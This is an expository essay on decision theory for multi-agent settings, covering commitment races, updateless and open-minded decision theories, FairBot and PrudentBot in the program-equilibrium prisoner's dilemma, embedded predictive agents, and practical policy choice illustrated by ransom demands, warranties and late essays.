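One reader of Demski's post argued that no way of playing multiplayer games can be best, because the best choice depends on which other players exist. Another reader gave a short proof of this for games with more than one equilibrium. If some opponents aim for one equilibrium and some for another, no single strategy is the best reply to all of them. In Chicken, for example, always going straight is the best reply to drivers who always swerve, but it leads to a crash, the worst outcome, against drivers who never swerve.

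Demski accepted this but didn't think it answered him. With a single agent, no policy is best in every environment, but one can still say which is best given the agent's uncertainty about its environment. He wanted an equally satisfying account of games, with no special rules for reasoning about other agents. The first reader replied that game theory doesn't require players to reason; biologists use it, for example, to explain the three mating strategies of the side-blotched lizard. On this view, game theory sets a limit on what any decision theory can achieve.

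A reader raised a different objection, arguing that opponents can't exploit an agent for thinking more. The reader described a program that takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. In Chicken, this program swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will, so it swerves against a madman who always goes straight. But if a clever opponent turns himself into a madman to exploit it, the reader argued, the program can go straight, because its choice also influences the thinking that led him to do this.

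Someone then asked what a person should do against such a program if it had enough computing power to simulate her. He said he would go straight, because the program would predict this and swerve. The first reader conceded that a person who trusts arithmetic to be consistent beats the program. She gets 4 and the program gets 1, although it can calculate far more than she can.

### Commitment races

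Kokotajlo (2019) gave the problem its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless it is worried about its reputation. It therefore has a strong reason to commit before it learns what others have committed to.

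Agents that try to be fair can also end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit early to punishing bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard rules for dividing a gain. Nash's rule maximises the product of what the two sides get, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

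Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. Ben has no use for more than $50. Nash's rule gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ann $66.67 and Ben $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben to Nash's, their demands add up to $116.67. Each thinks the other is demanding an unfair share, so they don't agree and both get nothing.

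One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to think of better ones. They would all gain if everyone waited, but each gains by committing a little before the others. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can do so by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't commit at the time. He doesn't claim to know that commitment races will be a serious problem.

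### Using information and being exploited through it

Soto argued in February 2024 that the difficulty is a basic trade-off between using information about other agents and ignoring it. Suppose Ann's policy is to go straight only if Ben swerves. She never crashes, because she responds to what she learns about Ben. But if Ben knows her policy, he can make her swerve by going straight. She can prevent this by going straight whatever he does, but then she crashes if he goes straight too.

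Ann can also get such information without looking at Ben, by thinking about his incentives. If she concludes that he will go straight, she will swerve. She may therefore have a reason to commit before she thinks about him at all.

Soto points out that she can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything she had learned, and Ben could exploit that dependence too. If the decision didn't depend on the facts, she wouldn't be using them. She could escape the trade-off if she knew exactly when each fact would be useful, since she could commit to using it only then. People and programs rarely have this much information about their future. Soto concludes that no rule can determine what to update on for every prior, and thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems would reach the same answer.

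Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information. It reacts to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't hurt it unless someone punishes it just for knowing things. Soto agreed, but said the agent still faces a trade-off in deciding whether to let its acts depend on what it learns. Each agent has to decide this from its own prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

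One proposed compromise is to update on the results of one's own thinking but not on ordinary observations. An agent that does this still pays Omega after an ordinary coin toss, and it never has a reason to stop thinking. In Chicken, it swerves if it works out that Ben has committed to going straight. The reader who proposed this accepted that it would lose in some cases, such as a counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. Soto replied that the line between thinking and observing isn't sharp. He would adopt the rule only if confident that others would too, since agents that don't follow it can exploit those that do.

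### Commitments with conditions

Ann can choose a policy between always swerving and always going straight. She can swerve if Ben's policy is to swerve, and otherwise go straight just often enough that he would do better by swerving. If Ben commits to going straight and Ann goes straight with probability t, he gets 4 × (1 − t) on average. When t is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 he would have got by swerving. With t at 30%, Ben gets 2.8 and Ann gets 0.7, though she could have had 1 by always swerving.

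If Ben works out her policy before he chooses his own, he does better to swerve, and they get 3 each. If he commits without considering her policy, she has given up 0.3 and gained nothing. She is then in the same position as someone who refuses a blackmailer and is ruined. Ben may also commit to punishing anyone with a policy like hers.

Such conditions can at least keep a small disagreement from causing a large loss. In the dispute over the $100, Ben could accept Ann's demand for $66.67 with probability 74%. Ann would then expect $49.33, slightly less than if she had asked for $50, so she gains nothing by demanding more, and they still make a deal about three times in four. For this to work, each side has to know roughly how far apart their ideas of fairness are, and be able to randomise in a way the other can trust.

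In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed that agents not simulate each other until they have committed. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. He then claimed only that his method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster.

One proposal for making policies less rigid is open-minded updatelessness. The agent follows the policy that its prior recommends, but can revise that prior when it thinks of possibilities it had never considered. If Ann committed to going straight before it occurred to her that Ben could commit too, she can reconsider because of that possibility, without simply responding to what Ben has done.

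A possible objection is that opponents will exploit this openness. One defender replied that if the agent knows of a specific danger, it can weigh that danger when deciding whether to stay open, and if it knows of none, it has no good reason to assume that openness will hurt it. Soto sees the proposal as a way to find out which partial commitments look safe, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off.

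### Programs that read each other's code

The prisoner's dilemma gives clearer results than Chicken if each player is a program that can read the other's code. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

A simple program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program to play for them. This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make both programs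 defect.

If both programs try to do better by simulating their opponent, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

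Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if the other provably does. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this.

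In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led an agent to take the smaller bill. Here it leads to cooperation because FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against a copy of itself by the same argument.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this proof to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If a player replaced her FairBot with a program that defects, there would be no correct proof that it cooperates, so the other FairBot would defect too, and she would get 1 instead of 2. If her new program cooperated, she would get at most 2.

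Two versions of FairBot cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different systems of axioms. A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

They consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody. They compare this to going out with a cold and infecting one's friends, to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Before cooperating, their second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program on the left gets from each opponent.

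| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five opponents, but Barasz and colleagues show that no program is best against every possible opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. PrudentBot scores 1 against TrollBot, while a program that always cooperates scores 2.

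FairBot has a logical model of the other agent, because it works out from the agent's code what it must do instead of estimating how often similar programs have cooperated. Demski nevertheless sees a kind of learning in it. One can calculate what such programs do by a method that resembles a repeated game, in which "provable" means "true in every round so far". FairBot then behaves like a player who cooperates until her opponent first defects, then never cooperates again. Demski takes this as support for his view that agents need to learn about each other to reach an equilibrium.

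Proofs don't settle every game. Barasz and colleagues report that programs similar to FairBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining, but the researchers offer no way to solve those problems. In Chicken, both programs can rule out a crash without settling who should swerve. The results also depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of code, which people, companies and governments can't provide.

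### Agents that predict their own acts

An agent that can't read another agent's code has to learn about that agent from experience. If both are learning, each has to predict behaviour that depends on its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that deal with this by predicting themselves along with everything else. Such an agent assigns probabilities to a list of possible "universes", each of which generates both the agent's observations and its acts. The agent updates on both, so its own act can be evidence about what another agent will do.

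Suppose the agent is playing a prisoner's dilemma. With probability s, its opponent has the same policy and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent's choice is unrelated and could go either way with equal probability. If the agent starts out equally unsure of its own choice, then:

Cooperate: 2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s

Defect: 3 × (1 − s)/2 + 1 × (1 + s)/2 = 2 − s

The agent uses evidential decision theory and cooperates if s is above one half. Meulemans and colleagues chose this theory partly because it can make cooperation rational, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. They argue that similarity between agents is common, since agents may have the same origin or arrive independently at the same solution to a problem. Even so, it is still difficult to tell similar reasoning from a shared background influence.

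Their main result about prediction, like Kim and Lee's theorem about AIQI, requires a grain of truth, which here means that the agent must give some prior weight to the universe it is actually in. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth, even if other agents keep changing as they learn. This condition is difficult to meet. Suppose Ann has a list of policies that Ben might follow, and Ben has a list for Ann. Ann's best policy depends on her list and may not be on Ben's. If Ben adds it, his own best policy may change to one that isn't on Ann's list, and so on.

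Reflective oracles, which would also give AIQI its grain of truth, had already solved this problem for agents that don't treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that do, and construct an alternative to the oracle. They prove that such agents eventually settle into what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the agents are. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

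This work supplies the learning that Demski thought was missing, but these agents aren't updateless. They revise their beliefs after every act and observation and then choose the best continuation. Such an agent would refuse to pay Omega after the coin had landed heads.

An agent that predicts its own acts may also fail to trust itself. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, studies a similar agent with a reflective oracle. It plans only its next act and predicts the rest, because a hardware fault might later change what it does. In one example, the agent could swim to a better island, but after jumping in it could also let itself sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent sees only a 40% chance that it would swim once in the water, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent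 with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken. He leaves open how such agents would play against copies of themselves.

### When a summary of others' behaviour is enough

Often Ann only has to know what share q of the others swerve. This is enough when they are strangers who know nothing about her policy. Going straight is worth 4q and swerving is worth 1 + 2q, so she should go straight if q is above one half. If 60% swerve, going straight is worth 2.4 and swerving 2.2. It doesn't matter whether they swerve out of caution or because they have studied game theory.

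But she can't tell from the 60% what would happen if she became known for always going straight. Everyone might then swerve, which would be worth 4 to her, or everyone might refuse to swerve to punish her, which would be worth 0. If she uses the same road every day, she can try the policy openly and see how others respond. She still needs only a summary of what others do, but she needs a separate one for each policy.

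If Ann meets Ben only once and he can predict her policy, she has no such record. She has to work out how he would respond to each policy she might adopt, which requires a model of how he reasons, including about her. If Ben is an exact copy of her in the same position, then under evidential reasoning both should swerve, because they get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If he isn't a copy, and he is waiting to see what she will do, even an accurate model of him may not be enough for her to decide. They may need something outside their own calculations to settle who swerves, such as a traffic rule they both learned before they met.

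## Policy choice as a working rule for ordinary decisions

Driving on the agreed side of the road is a policy that most people adopt once and never reconsider. Should a person make her other decisions this way too? The practical case for doing so has three premises:

1. In most decisions, policy choice and act choice agree.
2. Where other people predict one's policy, policy choice does better.
3. A method that usually makes no difference, and helps when it does make one, is a safe default.

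If all three are true, a person can use policy choice at home and at work without first forming an opinion about Omega.

### How often other people respond to a policy

The first premise relies on the earlier result that the two methods agree when a policy matters only through the act it produces in the current situation. Decision theorists disagree widely about how many decisions meet this condition.

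Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem. He counts a situation as Newcomb-like whenever others act on information about what someone will decide, and that person doesn't control how the information gets out. For example, people judge each other's trustworthiness from faces and tone of voice, and they usually get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a flat with them. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he tailored his pitch to what he expected each of them to like.

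In his main example, a candidate who arrives at a job interview looking confident gets a job worth $100,000, however she then behaves. If she arrives looking shy and acts timidly, she gets nothing. If she arrives looking shy and acts boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Once she is in the room, being timid can only help. But people who know they will be bold look confident, while people who know they will be timid look shy, so a policy of being bold is worth $100,000 and a policy of being timid is worth nothing. Being bold would be the better policy even if the link between plan and appearance were weak. If planning to be bold raised her chance of looking confident by just one percentage point, it would gain her $1,000 on average and put at most $10 at risk.

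Wyeth takes nearly the opposite view in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025). He writes that in the real world "there are essentially no Newcomb-like problems", and that evidential decision theory (EDT) is an excellent approximation in practice. He doubts that people have lost anything by not following updateless decision theory (UDT), except perhaps those who are bad at lying about what they would do.

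Elsewhere he separates three kinds of theory. An action theory is about which act is best, assuming that the decision-maker affects the world only through her acts. A policy theory is about which policy is best when others may be able to read it. An agent theory is about which physical agent it would be best to build, so it also has to cover limited computing power and damaged hardware. He classes causal decision theory (CDT) as an action theory and functional decision theory (FDT) as a policy theory. He thinks FDT beats CDT in very few cases unless the agents are simple, exact programs that can be copied perfectly. In his view, it is hard to work out the logical connection between two people's choices, and such connections probably weaken quickly when minds are similar but not identical.

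The two views are closer than they look. Soares concedes that in many of his cases, what others know about a person doesn't change her payoffs enough to matter. He also says that a CDT agent who saw the interview coming would commit herself to being bold. Her plan causes her appearance, so she can do this without a logical link to the interviewer's judgement. His examples are good evidence that policies chosen in advance matter in social life, but weak evidence that people need FDT. Wyeth's exception for bad liars may also cover many people, at least when they deal with those who know them well.

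So the first premise is plausible for most decisions. Nobody is predicting what most people will have for lunch or which way they will walk to work. But the exceptions tend to involve employers, relatives and rivals, and they include some of the most important decisions a person makes.

### A ransom demand

Suppose criminals break into firms' computers, lock up their data and demand $20,000 to release it. The data are worth $100,000 to the firm, and the criminals keep their word. They prefer victims who will pay, so they attack firms known to pay more often than firms known to refuse:

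| The firm is known to | Yearly chance of an attack | Loss if attacked | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Refuse | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Refusing is the better policy, although a firm that is already under attack saves $80,000 by paying. This result agrees with the second premise, but it depends heavily on the 1% chance that a refuser is attacked. If that chance were above 2%, paying would be the better policy. An attack costs a refuser five times as much as a payer, so refusing is better only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than four-fifths.

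The figures in the table also don't show what would happen if a particular firm started refusing. Firms that refuse may be the ones with good security, which would keep their attack rate low whether or not they paid. If refusing lowered the attack rate of a firm with poor security only to 5%, it would cost the firm $5,000 a year. Criminals who don't check who pays would attack the firm 10% of the time under either policy. A firm that isn't sure whether criminals check should refuse only if it is more than 89% confident that they do.

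The criminals also have to believe that the firm will refuse. A firm that had a reputation for refusing but quietly paid would have an expected cost of only $200 a year, so announcing a refusal policy is weak evidence that the firm will follow it. Concern for its reputation won't always make a firm refuse, either. If paying once made criminals expect it to pay forever, its expected cost would rise by $1,000 a year, and this would take 80 years to cancel out the $80,000 it saved by paying. The firm may need a binding commitment, such as a contract that forbids payment.

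The second premise, that policy choice does better where others predict one's policy, therefore holds only if one has a good enough estimate of how they will respond. A firm that refuses on principle without making that estimate may do worse than one that never thinks about policies.

### When the prior is poor

Suppose the firm believes that refusing will lower its attack rate to 1%, but the rate will actually stay at 10%. Refusing then costs the firm $10,000 a year, which is $8,000 more than paying would. If it never revises its prior, it will lose that extra $8,000 every year.

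In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Wyeth objects to how UDT handles bad priors. All agents can suffer from them, but he thinks reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence comes in. An updateless agent doesn't let evidence replace its prior, so it may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong, even about mathematics. Wyeth also asks how far back the agent should go to choose the beliefs that determine its commitments. After a week of conversations with people who work on the theory, he concluded that they don't agree on this. Going back to a time before the agent existed would mean choosing commitments while knowing nothing about the world.

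In his later post, Wyeth imagines that Omega tosses a coin and offers $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000, but only to someone who would have turned down the $10. Turning it down is worth $500 on average and taking it is worth $5, so anyone who hears of the offer before the toss should resolve to turn it down. For someone who already knows the coin landed tails when she first hears of the offer, Wyeth leans towards taking the money in some circumstances and not in others. He also asks what she should do if Omega instead demands $10 from her, and keeps demanding another $10 because of the same toss.

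He advises people who want to be updateless to start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they adopt the rule. They would then keep the commitments they would make from now on, but owe nothing on coin flips whose results they already knew. He wants artificial agents to keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. An agent that bargained from a prior over all possible universes would give up benefits in our universe for the sake of universes its designers know they don't live in, and he thinks such an agent would be failing to do what its designers want.

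In the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader asked whether only updateless agents have this problem. An ordinary Bayesian might start out confident that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples. She would then never eat one, and no evidence would reach her in time to correct her. If evidence did arrive, though, she would give up her mistake, whereas a fully updateless agent would keep acting on it.

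Demski's post includes a compromise called Eventual Learning. The agent is updateless, but its prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward without limit. The agent can therefore still pay Omega after a recent coin toss, but it must eventually update on everything it observes.

A firm can do something similar by reviewing its ransom policy every January, using the past year's records of attacks across its industry. Its own records would help little, since even a firm that pays suffers an attack only about once in ten years. It must not hold the review while criminals have its data. Otherwise it will find only that paying saves $80,000, and criminals will know this when they choose their victims.

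### Observations nobody foresaw

Nobody can list in advance every observation that a policy might have to cover. Ken Binmore recounts in *Making decisions in large worlds* that Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, held that the theory is valid only in a "small world", where you can always work out beforehand how to respond to anything you might observe. In a large world, some decisions have to wait until the situation arises.

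Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, work out when a plan made in a small world will still look right after the planner has become aware of more possibilities. They assume that her total utility has the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

where u₁ depends only on the matters she has considered, u₂ depends only on the rest, and k is a constant. This is the same as saying that 1 + ku is the product of 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂, and Grant and Quiggin require both of these factors to be positive. They also assume that the chance events she has considered are independent of the ones she hasn't. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, so the best choice about the matters she has considered stays the same whatever she discovers about the others. If k is zero, the two utilities simply add up and the plan is safe even without independence.

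Grant and Quiggin call these conditions "quite stringent". To adapt one of their examples, suppose a woman in Houston is deciding whether to buy flood insurance, and it has never occurred to her that a flood would also close the shop where she works. The events aren't independent, because a flood that ruined her furniture would also stop her wages. If losing money hurts more when she is already short of it, the insurance is worth more than she calculated. Grant and Quiggin add that a person can't be certain she is unaware of something, but can infer from experience that her model is probably incomplete. She may then have reason to rely on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

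*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) proposes a way to plan without a complete list. The agent cuts off the decision tree where it becomes too complicated and estimates the value of reaching each cut. Chess programs similarly look some moves ahead, then score the resulting position instead of playing out every possible game.

The tree can also grow in ways the agent didn't expect, as in Hammond's example of Odysseus. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour, and they learned about the Sirens' singing too late to escape it. The sorceress Circe warned Odysseus about the singing and told him of options he hadn't known about, such as blocking his crew's ears with wax and having them tie him to the mast.

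Hammond's agent allows for surprises by giving some probability to an unmodelled change at certain points in the tree and estimating how well it would do if one happened. Suppose a traveller values a cheap fixed ticket at 100 and a flexible one at 95 if all goes as expected, but at 20 and 80 if something unforeseen happens. She should buy the flexible ticket if the probability of a surprise is above 1/13, or about 8%. She doesn't have to know what the surprise would be, although her estimates may be little better than guesses.

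A policy can therefore be partial. It can specify what to do after the observations the agent has thought of, and leave her to think again after any other. But other people can exploit this. Suppose the firm has a policy for criminals who threaten to destroy its data, and a gang threatens to publish the data instead. If the firm responds by doing whatever is best from that point on, any gang can get round its policy by making a threat it didn't anticipate. The firm would do better to ask which policy it would have adopted if it had thought of this threat beforehand. Open-minded updatelessness, mentioned earlier in connection with commitment races, treats new possibilities this way.

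### The cost of planning and the danger of lock-in

Planning takes time. When nobody responds to a person's policy, its only benefit is that she doesn't have to think about each case. If a good rule takes two hours to work out and saves ten minutes each time she uses it, she has to use it twelve times to break even. Even when others do respond, the gain can be modest. The firm in the ransom example saves $1,000 a year by choosing the better policy, which would cover the cost of only a few meetings.

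Partial plans also help. Hammond suggests limiting the detail in the model and then finding the best option within it. One way is to compare only a shortlist of options. The firm might consider three policies: always pay, never pay, and pay only if its backups have failed. With working backups, refusing might cost it $5,000 instead of $100,000, so it would refuse even if it decided on the spot.

A person who adopts a policy may also get stuck with a bad one. To avoid this, she can decide at the start when to reconsider it, choosing occasions that nobody can bring about to pressure her, such as a fixed date. As with early policy selection, there is no perfect moment to choose, and someone who waits too long may have to choose under pressure.

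People often have the reverse problem of being unable to commit to a policy when they want to. Wyeth points out that nobody can commit definitively to UDT, so anyone who adopts it has to consider that she may later be tempted to abandon it. A good plan allows for that temptation, just as the plan in the gym example allowed for forgetfulness.

The third premise is therefore too strong. Policy choice is a reasonable default for someone who makes partial plans, sets a time to review them and expects surprises, but a rigid policy based on a bad guess can be worse than no policy.

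### Telling whether a plain policy will do

Wyeth's own default is to start with the assumptions of action theory and correct them where they fail. Since policy choice and act choice agree in most decisions, it matters little which of them a person starts from, provided that she notices the exceptions. She can look for them by asking these questions in order:

1. *Would a different policy change which situations I face, or what I get in them, apart from the effects of the act itself?* If not, choose the best act when the time comes, or use a simple rule to save effort.
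2. *If it would, do I know how each policy turns out as a whole?* Trials or records are enough if people have had time to react to each policy and nothing else explains the difference. If they are available, choose the policy with the better results.
3. *If I don't know, can my policy still influence the people who respond to it?* If it can, estimate its effect on them, leaving out any correlation that has another cause.
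4. *If it is too late to influence them, have they already responded to a prediction of what I would do now?* If they haven't, choose the best act from here. If they have, the answer depends on whether a logical link to their prediction counts, and on whether to judge by the prior. Decision theorists disagree about both.
5. *Will I keep to the policy, and when will I look at it again?* This applies to any policy that affects what other people do.

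A plain policy, chosen without a model of how other people will respond, is enough if the first or second question settles the matter. The third question requires a causal model, and the fourth may require a logical one.

A shop offers a man a $60 extended warranty on a washing machine. He thinks there is an 8% chance that the machine will break down during the extra years, and a repair would cost $300. The warranty is therefore worth about $24 to him on average, and he could afford the repair. The shop sets its price for customers in general, so his own policy doesn't affect it. He needs only the first question to decide, and he should decline. He might also adopt the rule of declining warranties on anything he could afford to repair, so that he doesn't have to repeat the calculation for each purchase.

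Now consider a teacher deciding whether to accept late essays. Each late essay does 3 units of harm, because the student falls behind and the marking takes longer. Refusing to mark it does the student another 5 units of harm. Once an essay is late, accepting it is always better. But suppose she would get eight late essays a week if her students knew that she accepted them, and two if they knew that she didn't:

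Accept late essays: 8 × 3 = 24 units of harm

Refuse late essays: 2 × (3 + 5) = 16 units of harm

Refusing is the better policy as long as it keeps the number of late essays below three a week. The answer to the first question is yes, because her students respond to her policy. On the second, a colleague who refuses late work gets only two late essays a week, but his students are older and might be punctual anyway, so she moves on to the third question. Her students haven't yet learned her policy, so she can still influence them. She has to estimate how much of her colleague's success is due to his rule, but she doesn't need a logical model of her students. If she isn't sure of the estimate, she can announce the rule in September, count the late essays, and review it at the end of term.

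The fifth question is the hardest for her, because every late student will have an excuse, and if she accepts the good ones, the class will soon find out. She can announce an exception for illness at the start. If a student's house burns down, which that exception doesn't cover, she can ask which exception she would have announced in September if she had thought of it. She can safely accept that essay, because no student would set a house on fire to get another week.
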